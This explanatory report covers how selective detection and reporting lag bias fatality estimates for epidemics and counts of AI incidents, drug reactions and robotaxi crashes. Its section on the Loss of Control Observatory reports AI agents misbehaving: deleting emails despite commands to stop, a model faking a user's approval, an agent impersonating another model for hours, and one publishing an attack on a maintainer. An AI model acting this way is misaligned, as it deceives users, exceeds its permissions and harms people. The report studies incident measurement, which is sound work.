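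A few researchers suspected early on that the true fatality risk was low. *The emerging influenza pandemic* (Wilson and Baker, July 2009) used four methods to estimate the risk among people with symptoms in developed countries, and got results from 0.0004% to 0.06%. An earlier published estimate for Mexico was 0.4%. Governments meanwhile had to revise pandemic plans that depended partly on the fatality ratio, because nobody could estimate it reliably.

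### Why reporting lag does not cancel the bias

Selective detection and delayed deaths push the estimate in opposite directions, so the two errors sometimes cancel. With the 5-day doubling time and 15-day delay used earlier, the crude ratio for the disease with an observed risk of 8.3% would be one-eighth of that, or about 1.04%, which is very close to the true risk of 1%.

The agreement is a coincidence, because the size of one error depends on how fast the epidemic grows and how long patients take to die, while the size of the other depends on who gets tested. If cases doubled every 15 days instead, half the eventual deaths among the reported cases would have occurred, and the crude ratio would be 4.2%. Once the epidemic ended, it would reach 8.3%.

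Correcting only one of the errors can therefore make an estimate worse. An analyst who adjusted the 1.04% only for delay would get 8.3%. Similarly, Angelopoulos and colleagues calculated a crude fatality ratio of 6.9% from worldwide COVID-19 data for April 18, 2020, already well above the 1.38% that *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* had reached by combining several kinds of data. Using only resolved cases tripled the crude ratio to 20.7%. Countries were recording deaths much more reliably than recoveries; the United States had about 40,000 deaths and only 70,000 recorded recoveries.

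Lipsitch and colleagues write that early estimates of the fatality risk in the 2009 pandemic ranged from below that of seasonal flu to about 1%, roughly half that of the 1918 pandemic. The lower estimates would have justified a modest response, and the higher ones a massive intervention. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers differed on which of the two biases was more important.

Case records show how long past cases took to resolve, so analysts can use them to estimate delays. But the records omit mild cases that nobody detected, so every correction for selective detection needs information from outside them.

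### Following a fully observed group

One solution is to study a group in which nearly everyone gets tested, sick or not. In February 2020, Japan quarantined the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* with 3,711 passengers and crew aboard. By February 20, officials had carried out 3,063 tests and confirmed 619 COVID-19 infections. Of the people infected, 318 had no symptoms when tested, and ordinary surveillance would have missed most of them.

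*Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (Russell, Hellewell and colleagues, 2020) adjusted for deaths still to come and estimated that 1.3% of infected people on the ship would die (95% confidence interval 0.38% to 3.6%), and 2.6% of those with symptoms.

Such a result applies elsewhere only if the group resembles the wider population or analysts can adjust for the differences. The average age on the ship was 58, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people, so Russell and colleagues applied the Chinese fatality rates for each age group to the ship's patients with symptoms. At those rates, about 15 of these patients, or 5%, would have died. The estimated fatality rate on the ship was 2.6%, about half of that, so they halved the overall Chinese rate of 2.3% to get 1.2%. Including infections without symptoms lowered the estimate to 0.6%.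 The crude ratio of deaths to cases in China on March 4 was 3.7%.

Besides the age difference, people who book long cruises may be healthier than others of their age, and patients from the ship may have received different medical care from those in China.

A fully observed group is also usually small. Russell and colleagues had only seven deaths. They estimated that 6.4% of infected people aged 70 or over would die, with an interval of 2.6% to 13%. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the eventual count for roughly this group as 11 deaths among 330 infections, or 3.3%, although the ages of a few of the dead were unknown. For all ages, *Considering Interim Interventions to Control COVID-19 Associated Morbidity and Mortality* reports 712 cases and about 13 deaths, or 1.8%. The early estimates were too high for older people and too low overall, though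 both later figures fell within the original intervals.

Even so, data from the ship gave a better indication of severity than much larger datasets did. Using figures from March 5, Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19* that the fatality risk was 0.6% on the ship, 3.5% in China and 4.2% across 82 other countries and territories. They thought the lower estimates were probably closest to the truth.

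Health workers can create a similar group through contact tracing, by asking patients whom they have met and starting to follow those people before any of them fall ill. Who enters the data then doesn't depend on who becomes severely ill or dies. Lipsitch and colleagues suggest that a small study of this kind may be more accurate than a large database compiled for another purpose. They acknowledge, however, that health workers could not do this routinely during the large Ebola outbreaks in West Africa.

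### Random antibody surveys

Many infections leave antibodies in the blood, so testing a random sample of people can reveal infections that no doctor saw. The New Zealand survey estimated that 18.3% of the population, or 781,867 people, had caught the H1N1 virus. Dividing the country's 35 known deaths by that number gives 4.5 deaths per 100,000 infections.

The method assumes that the people who give blood are representative and that antibodies reliably indicate recent infection. The second assumption can fail because earlier viruses may have left similar antibodies. Van Kerkhove and colleagues found that before the pandemic, about 5% of people, and 14% of those aged 65 or over, had antibodies that reacted to the H1N1 virus. A survey taken only afterward would have counted them as infected. The researchers instead measured the increase between samples taken before and after the pandemic,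 and estimated that 24% of all people and 47% of those aged 5 to 19 had caught the virus. Errors in the blood test also need correcting, especially when few people have been infected.

Surveys correct only the number of infections. If doctors attribute some influenza deaths to heart disease or pneumonia, the fatality estimate will be too low even if the survey is accurate. This may partly explain why the New Zealand figure is less than a quarter of Van Kerkhove and colleagues' global figure, which is based on estimated total deaths rather than confirmed deaths.

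Antibody surveys also come too late to guide the first decisions. Researchers first need a test for the new virus, and a survey will find few infections until many people have had the disease. When Presanis and colleagues studied the first wave of H1N1, no validated antibody test was widely available.

### Multipliers up the severity pyramid

Epidemiologists often picture an epidemic as a pyramid. Infected people form the base, and above them are smaller and smaller groups who develop symptoms, see a doctor, enter the hospital and die. Even if no single dataset covers the whole pyramid, an analyst can estimate the share of people who move from each level to the next and multiply the shares.

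Presanis and colleagues combined data from several sources to estimate the death rate among people with H1N1 symptoms. Surveys suggested that about 52% of these people sought medical care. Of those who sought care, an estimated 2.9% entered the hospital, based on data from Milwaukee, which tested many mild cases early in the epidemic. An estimated 2.7% of hospital patients died, based on data from New York City, which mainly tested hospital patients. Multiplying these percentages gives a death rate of about 0.04%. Including deaths outside the hospital raised the estimate to 0.048%, with an interval of 0.026% to 0.096%.

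This calculation assumes that a share measured in one place holds in another, and that the analyst knows how complete the records are at each level. Presanis and colleagues assumed, based on investigations of two other outbreaks, that testing and reporting captured only 20% to 35% of the patients who sought care. When they treated detection as perfect at every level, the estimate rose to 0.081%. Errors also compound, so if three multipliers are each 25% too high, the final estimate will be almost twice the true value.

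As a shortcut, they then used a New York telephone survey to estimate how many people had been ill. This gave a fatality risk of 0.007%, about one-seventh of the first estimate. The survey probably counted too many people, because colds and other infections also cause flu-like symptoms. About 12% of respondents reported a flu-like illness, compared with 20.8% in a similar survey in the fall of 2003, before flu season had properly begun.

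Presanis and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between their two estimates, which still left planners with a wide range. If 10% of Americans developed symptoms, the first estimate implied 7,800 to 29,000 deaths and the second implied 1,500 to 2,700.

Health authorities can collect the necessary data more efficiently if they plan ahead. Garske and colleagues proposed following the first cases closely to learn what share need hospital care, then studying a sample of hospital patients to learn what share die. To estimate a fatality risk of 0.5% to within about half its value, this design requires about 1,100 closely followed cases, provided that 200 patients have already entered the hospital. Estimating the risk directly would require 3,200. The reduction depends on both shares staying constant, but hospitals may change their admission rules as an epidemic grows.

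### Capture-recapture

Investigators can also use two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many cases both lists missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a hospital's list has 60 cases, a laboratory's list has 40, and 12 cases appear on both. The laboratory found 12 of the hospital's 60 cases, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all cases, its 40 cases imply a total of 200:

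**estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200**

Together the lists contain 88 different people, so by this estimate 112 cases appear on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is so small. An overlap of 12 could arise by chance if the true total were anywhere from about 135 to 350.

The more serious difficulty is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that appearing on one does not make a case any more or less likely to appear on the other. Severe cases tend to break this assumption because they are easier for everyone to find. Imagine that the true total is 200, of which 40 cases are severe and 160 mild. The hospital finds 70% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and the laboratory finds 60% and 10%:

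| | True cases | Hospital's list | Laboratory's list | Average number on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 28 | 24 | 16.8 |
| Mild | 160 | 32 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The lists are the same length as before, but they now share 20 cases on average. The estimate is therefore 60 × 40 ÷ 20, or 120, which is 80 too low. The overlap is larger because both lists are more likely to include severe cases, but the analyst in effect treats it as evidence that the lists are nearly complete.

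Here the analyst can solve the problem by estimating severe and mild cases separately. This gives 28 × 24 ÷ 16.8 = 40 severe cases and 32 × 16 ÷ 3.2 = 160 mild ones, for the correct total of 200. The method works only if the analyst knows which characteristics make a case easy to find and both lists record them. Even then, the estimate leaves out any case that has no chance of appearing on either list.

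Some errors make the estimated total too high. If patients who go to the hospital no longer need the laboratory, the two lists will share too few cases. Poor record matching has the same effect. An analyst who missed 3 of the original 12 shared cases, perhaps because of misspelled names, would calculate 60 × 40 ÷ 9, or about 267.

### When comparisons survive

Sometimes an analyst only needs to know whether cases are rising or falling. If the authorities always detect 10% of cases, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 cases appears in the records as a rise from 100 to 200. Both counts are far too low, but their ratio is correct because the detection rate is the same for both. If detection instead rises from 10% to 20% while the true number stays at 1,000, recorded cases still rise from 100 to 200.

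Comparisons of severity require the ratio d/m to stay constant. Even then, the relative risk can be distorted. Suppose a disease kills 1% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and fatal cases are nine times as likely to be detected as nonfatal ones in both groups. The observed risks are 8.3% and 50%, so older patients appear to face six times the risk instead of ten. The odds ratio doesn't change, and older patients have 11 times the odds of death in both the population and the records. When death is rare in both groups, risks and odds are almost the same, so the relative risk barely changes either. For example, true risks of 0.1% and 0.2% would appear as about 0.9% and 1.8%.

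Detection rates usually change during an outbreak. If the share of mild cases detected falls from 30% to 10% because laboratories are overwhelmed, the observed risk in the first example rises from 2.9% to 8.3% without any change in the disease. Until May 20, 2009, about 3% of confirmed H1N1 patients in Milwaukee were in the hospital, and in the following weeks the share was 6% to 8%. Presanis and colleagues concluded that the city was testing fewer mild cases, so they used only the earlier data to estimate how often patients needed hospital care.

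The cause of such a change is not always so clear. During July 2009, the share of Argentina's reported H1N1 patients who had died rose from 2.2% to 5.9%. *An Analysis of 332 Fatalities Infected with Pandemic 2009 Influenza A (H1N1)* (Balanzat, Hertlein and colleagues, 2012) reports that the high mortality at first looked like an artifact of surveillance, but officials remained worried that the disease was behaving differently in Argentina. More selective testing could have produced the rise, but so could delayed deaths among earlier cases or a real change in severity, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

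Comparisons between treatments are even more vulnerable to selective detection, because treatment can affect which cases are recorded. Lipsitch and colleagues give an invented example in which 60% of hospitalized patients die, compared with 80% of patients who stay at home. People who stay at home and survive have only a 5% chance of being recorded, while everyone else has a 40% or 50% chance. Among recorded cases, the fatality risk is 65% for hospitalized patients and 97% for those who stay at home, so hospital care appears to reduce the risk by 32 percentage points instead of 20. With a different set of detection rates, the apparent reduction is only 12 points.

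An analyst who knew those detection rates could correct the distortion, but outbreak databases seldom show why a case was included. Lipsitch and colleagues therefore recommend recording where and how health workers found each patient, whether in a clinic, through contact tracing or at a funeral.

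## Public incident databases and users' posts

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect reports of AI harm from around the world. Both depend mainly on news coverage, so the failures they include are mostly ones that journalists considered newsworthy. Researchers have recently begun to search users' posts as well. These posts reveal other kinds of failure, but which kinds they reveal depends on who posts and why.

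### How cases enter the databases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. New entries often concern old events. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database gained between May and July 2026. Of the first 122, 41 happened in those three months and 47 happened before 2026, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

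At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against treating the batch as a sample of the world's AI harms, which would put a tenth of them in Kosovo. Searches like this preserve cases that the international media missed, but they make nowcasting unreliable, because no one can predict from past delays which country's old newspapers an editor will read next.

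The OECD mostly uses software to find and classify incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters that mention AI into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated news. About 1,000 clusters a day yield around 10 incidents or hazards, although the OECD elsewhere gives an average of 30. The lower figure fits Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, which put the monitor's growth at about 330 entries a month when the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total. At that rate, the monitor added as many entries in three and a half months as the database had gathered in its whole history. Both projects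 were tracking events in the same world, so the gap comes from how each one finds and defines a case.

Automation also produces duplicates. The monitor attaches articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit filed a year after a death could enter as a new incident. The monitor can also record many incidents as one. In August 2026 it recorded a news story about another organization's count of more than 300 incidents in July as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

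The OECD changed the monitor's method in November 2024, which makes trends in its data harder to interpret. The earlier software judged single sentences from news articles. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of the sentences it flagged in a test were flagged correctly. But 245 of the 339 test examples described real incidents, a far larger share than in a day's news, so the software was probably less accurate in use. The OECD is now relabeling older records with the new method. Until it finishes, a jump or dip around November 2024 may come from the change in method.

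News coverage favors severe cases, as hospital-based testing for a disease does. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, argue that news stories also favor incidents that are novel, emotive or centered on a person, and harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths. A coding agent that deletes a folder and lies about it rarely meets these criteria. The AI Incident Database does include a similar case, in which an agent tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop. The user was Meta's director of AI alignment, which probably helped the case get attention.

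A preference for novelty can even reverse a trend, with reports falling while incidents rise, because the hundredth invented court citation is less newsworthy than the first. Publicity can also lead to more publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* notes that in early 2026 the database's own blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study".

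### Checking the database against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which a news-based count of incidents can be tested against mandatory reports. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it, and to report its autonomous mileage every year. Companies that fail to report face penalties.

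Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared them with the state's collision reports from January 2019 onward. (They count 85 months of overlap, although those dates span only 74.)

| | AI Incident Database | California collision reports |
|---|---|---|
| How a case gets in | Mostly through news coverage | Legal duty to report |
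| Most cases in one month | 4 | 22 |
| Months without a case | 54% | None |
| Lasting shifts in level detected | 3 | 5, of which 2 match the database's |

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the number of cases and whether it was rising. The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

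**kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.062 is almost none.

The method itself causes part of the disagreement. It assigns any month without incidents to the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which applied to 46 of the 85 months in the database. The collision reports never fell into that phase, so the two sources could not match in those months. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is somewhat better than the headline figure suggests, but still poor.

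Small counts also weaken the correlation. Suppose California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database recorded each one with the same 7% probability. It would then record about 0.6 incidents a month, close to its actual average. Even with no bias, this hypothetical database's correlation with the collision reports would be only about 0.4, because random variation dominates such small counts. The real correlation is well below that. Some of the remaining gap reflects a difference in subject matter, since the database also includes near-misses, software faults and events outside California. The rest comes from which collisions journalists choose to cover.

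### Why correcting for lag did not help

Reporting lag is an obvious possible source of bias. The mean delay between a self-driving incident and a report of it was 170 days. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies that half the reports appear within about 17 days, while 18% take more than six months. If the calculation includes every article about an incident, as the description of the method suggests, some of the long delays come from follow-up coverage. A story about a trial two years after a crash would raise the mean even if the crash made the news the same day.

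The researchers tried shifting one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. Assuming that the database ran two months behind the collision reports gave the best match, but raised the correlation only to 0.199. No shift produced a statistically significant result. A single shift corrects only roughly for delays that range from a day to years, but a better correction would probably not have changed much, because lag was a small part of the problem.

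The analysis appears to date incidents by when they happened. If so, reporting lag mainly affects the latest months, since reports of a crash in 2020 had years to arrive. Nowcasting therefore adjusted only the last six months of a series of more than six years. It could not correct for the many collisions that never made the news.

The share of collisions that make the news also changes with public attention. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations, and its collisions fell from six to eight a month to nearly zero. Yet self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because media coverage had surged. The increase was well within the range of chance, but someone relying on the database could not have told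 that one of California's two main sources of robotaxi collisions had stopped operating.

### Rates, trends and severity in the self-driving data

California's mileage records make it possible to calculate an incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was essentially flat, while the rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would amount to about 1.1 over four years. That drop is large compared with the average rate of 1.67, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a trend at least this strong in more than a quarter of such datasets.

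Abraham and colleagues interpret the result as suggesting that the number of incidents reflects growing deployment rather than growing risk. The data are compatible with that but too sparse to establish it. The incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California, so an incident in Arizona would raise the rate even though the miles driven there are missing from the denominator. Even a clear fall in the rate would be ambiguous, because journalists may lose interest in minor robotaxi mishaps as the cars become familiar.

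The direction of the trend also depends on technical choices. When the researchers fitted a straight line to monthly incident counts over the whole period, they found no trend (p = 0.775). A regression designed for counts showed incidents rising by 44% about every 37 months (p = 0.007). When they counted by report date instead of incident date, the trend was downward.

The share of severe incidents is also hard to estimate. The database rates 72 of the 75 incidents as negligible or minor and none as severe, although people died in self-driving and driver-assistance crashes during the period, including a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car. The ratings come from a database field about national security, so they seem to reflect an incident's effect on society or regulation more than physical injury.

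Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot classify the risk from such data alone, and propose that expert panels also read the reports. In their demonstration, they excluded Tesla incidents, where a human was supervising, and looked only at California. They assumed that companies do not make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They then identified three turning points from the reports: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal after October 2023. These are real changes in the number of cars on the road, but the method could not have detected a car becoming more dangerous, because the researchers assumed that this does not happen. They also already knew what had happened when they identified the turning points.

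### Deepfakes and a weak measure of exposure

The same researchers' second case, deepfakes, has no independent record to check against because no law requires anyone to report them. They analyzed 296 deepfake incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. Reporting lag was a smaller problem here: for incidents since 2021, the median lag was one day, and 97.7% of incidents appeared within four months. The researchers scaled up the counts for the latest four months to allow for missing reports, by as much as a factor of five for the most recent month.

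Exposure was much harder to measure. The number of deepfakes was unknown, so Abraham and colleagues used GitHub stars as a proxy. Programmers click these to bookmark or endorse a software project. Abraham and colleagues added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years, assuming that old tools fall out of use. A star shows that somebody noticed a tool, but not whether that person ran it, how many videos they made or whether they harmed anyone. People who use commercial apps may leave no stars.

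The researchers then compared each month's incident count with the count they would expect from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. Incidents rose above the expected level in March 2022 and on average stayed above it for the following 43 months, though the raw count did not surge until 2023. The database at first recorded fewer than one deepfake incident about every three months, and after the March 2022 break it averaged 6.5 a month.

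The researchers found the same break when they made stars lose value faster and when they changed several other settings. One arbitrary setting is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the checks cannot show that stars are a good measure of exposure, because every version relied on them. Also, if the true rate of harm per deepfake climbed steadily, the model would treat much of the climb as part of its smooth trend and leave it out of the estimated excess.

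In the last eight months of the data, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted signal was close to its historical average because its denominator, the number of stars, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents. A regulator might also respond very differently to the two labels they give the years since 2022, which are "endemic unmitigated" in the main analysis and "endemic mitigated" in the appendix, where they apply different thresholds to the same data.

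### Searching users' posts for misbehavior

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for cases that never become news by searching X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which people share their own conversations with AI systems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its prototype, which looked for signs of *scheming*, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a model's users or developers. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, such as openly disobeying an instruction. They excluded jailbreaks and misuse.

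The search ran from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The researchers then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Number remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a quick screen by a cheap language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
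| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate real-world incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

In one incident, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, acted on it, and later claimed that the user had sent it. In another, an agent was asked to start a different model, failed, and spent seven hours pretending to be that model. The highest-scoring case, at 8 out of 9, involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found, so users' posts include misbehavior that news-based collection misses.

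The exact number is less certain. A score of 5 meant that scheming-related behavior was a more plausible explanation than a mundane error, but the evidence might be partial or the behavior minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring at least a 6 would have cut the count to 182.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also rated. Claude agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect). But the researchers chose those posts to include examples of each behavior, so the test does not measure how many false alarms Claude would raise among 183,420 posts that were nearly all irrelevant. If Claude wrongly gave one post in 400 a score of 5 or more, about 460 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be false alarms. The researchers told Claude to choose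 the lower score when in doubt, which should reduce the problem, and they acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake.

Undercounting is probably a larger problem. People who use AI at work may be unable to share transcripts, and less technical users may not recognize what they have seen. Users of X also tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so their posts are likely to overrepresent coding agents and underrepresent chatbots in schools or hospitals. The search is especially weak at detecting scheming, because users can post only about deception that has been discovered, and a model that deceived people more skillfully would generate fewer posts. Several of the published examples came to light because the model admitted what it had done when the user confronted it.

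### What a fivefold increase in incidents means

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents between October 12 and November 12 and 319 between February 9 and March 12, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold. The researchers suggest that the faster growth in incidents may point to an increase in actual scheming, either because models became more inclined to scheme or because more people were using agents. They add that people may also have become more likely to post good evidence.

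The comparison weakens the explanation that people only talked more about misbehaving AI. If that were the only change, and the mix of posts had stayed the same, incidents would also have risen about 1.7-fold. Instead, the share of screened posts containing a credible incident nearly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, so something besides the volume of discussion must have changed.

The increase in reported incidents could have happened without any change in the models, because posts show what users noticed and shared but not how many sessions they ran. Suppose agent sessions tripled over those months and users became 63% more likely to post usable evidence when an agent misbehaved. Reported incidents would then increase 4.9-fold even if the rate of misbehavior per session stayed the same. If sessions increased tenfold and posting habits did not change, the same increase in reports would mean that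 the rate had fallen by about half.

Such changes are plausible. Several new agentic models came out between October and March, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. People who had been chatting with AI could now give it access to their files and email. A log showing that an agent deleted a folder against instructions is much clearer evidence than a strange reply from a chatbot. So posts could become more likely to clear the threshold simply because people had moved from chatbots to agents.

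Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method cannot establish models' propensity to scheme, which would require knowing how many interactions there were in which a model could have schemed but did not. But they think the data can indicate whether scheming is becoming more or less prevalent. This inference is reasonable if prevalence means the total number of incidents people encounter, and if posting habits have not changed much. It does not work for the rate per session, which a developer would need to know to judge whether a new model behaves better than the last one.

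### Was July 2026 a record?

In late August 2026 the Observatory announced that it had logged more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. News outlets reported a sharp deterioration, as in The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gave the exact figures as 306 and 158, along with a count of 338 for the 30 days to August 7. The periods differ in length, so daily averages are easier to compare:

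| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to August 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July was therefore about level with the month to March 12. The near-doubling looks dramatic because June was low. The running total also suggests a lull in the spring. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by August 9, according to IT之家. If that total includes the original 698, the average from March 13 to August 9 was about 6.4 a day.

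The 338 incidents in the 30 days to August 7 were a record, but the previous peak rate, 10.5 a day in March, would have produced 315 over the same period. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to 50 between two counts of this size, even if the underlying rate were identical. The rise from June to July is far too large for chance to explain, but it could reflect more misbehavior, more use of agents or more posting. Atherton mentions several notable developments involving AI agents that happened or received further coverage near the end of July, and such news may encourage people to share their own experiences. The Observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

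All these comparisons depend on the Observatory having kept the same search terms, scoring model and threshold after March. None of the three news reports indicates whether it did. Almost three-quarters of the original incidents scored exactly at the threshold, so a new model that scored posts slightly higher or lower could change the monthly count substantially. The number of posts that passed the first screen in June and July would help show whether people were posting more. Rescoring a sample of the March posts with the July software would show whether the scoring had changed.

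## Required reports on medicines, cars and AI

Journalists and users choose which AI failures to publicize. Official reporting systems leave less to choice by defining what to report and sometimes setting a deadline. Drug regulators have run such systems since the 1960s. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected drug reactions within 15 days of learning of them. Doctors and patients, who see the reactions first, mostly report voluntarily, so this requirement misses any reaction that nobody tells the manufacturer about.

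### How many drug reactions go unreported

Researchers can measure under-reporting by searching medical records for drug reactions and checking how many reached the regulator. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which makes correction difficult, because 100 reports would imply about 560 reactions if 82% went unreported and 5,000 if 98% did.

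Serious drug reactions are more likely to be reported than others in some settings, but not in all. In five studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so serious reactions were about four times as likely to be reported as the average reaction. If one reaction in 20 were serious, one report in five would describe a serious reaction. But in five hospital studies, the median share of serious reactions that went unreported was still 95%. An analyst therefore cannot assume the same bias toward severe cases in every setting.

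One reason for the bias is that some doctors believe only severe reactions need reporting. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of the attitudes of doctors and other professionals, and 95% of the studies found this belief.

Some voluntary systems do much better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which relies mainly on voluntary reports. This is probably because the collisions are easier to recognize than drug reactions. A pilot usually knows that a bird has hit the plane, whereas a patient's rash has many possible causes. AI harms vary in the same way. An agent that deletes a database leaves an obvious trace, but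 a chatbot's part in a user's worsening depression is as hard to establish as a drug reaction.

Aviation also has several groups reporting the same kind of event. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the wildlife reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare, which lacked common standards, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

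### Publicity and the age of a drug

Publicity can change the number of reports far more than any plausible change in a product. In 2007, New Zealand patients taking the thyroid drug Eltroxin were switched to tablets that looked different but had the same active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie recount in *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare* (2009) that the authorities had received 14 reports of adverse reactions in the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, they received more than 1,400, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the monthly rate. Some patients may really have felt worse, because expecting side effects can produce symptoms, so publicity can raise the number of events as well as the share that people report.

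Such surges do not follow every warning. In 2014, Hoffman and colleagues found little general sign of a surge in reports to the FDA after the agency's own safety alerts. An analyst who scaled down the counts after each alert would sometimes erase a real increase.

Drug-safety researchers have also looked for a typical pattern of reporting over a product's life. In 1984 Weber observed that reports on several anti-inflammatory drugs peaked about two years after launch and then fell, even where doctors kept prescribing them as often. One explanation is that doctors report more readily while a drug is new. In 2004 Hartnell and Wilson found the same pattern in US data on similar drugs. Regulators could correct for this "Weber effect" if it were universal, but Hoffman and colleagues found that most of the 62 drugs they studied, all approved between 2006 and 2010, did not follow it.

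The disagreement is a reason not to apply a standard reporting curve to AI products. A fall in reports two years after a chatbot's release could mean that the developer fixed the problems, users stopped bothering to report them, or users moved to a newer model.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators rarely know how many people have taken a medicine, so they often compare reports with other reports. Suppose a regulator has 100 reports on one product, of which 30 concern a particular harm, and 1,000 reports on all other products, of which 100 concern that harm:

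| | This harm | Other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other products | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* divides the odds that a report on the product concerns this harm by the same odds for the other products:

**reporting odds ratio = (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) = (30 × 900) ÷ (70 × 100) = 3.9**

The 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 to 6.2, so chance is unlikely to explain a ratio above 1. Regulators treat such a result as a signal that the product needs investigation.

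Exposure does not change the ratio because it multiplies both numbers in a row by the same factor. If twice as many people used the product, the regulator would expect 60 reports of this harm and 140 of others, and the ratio would still be 3.9. The ratio also stays the same if the product's users tend to report more, as long as the increase is proportionally equal for all harms.

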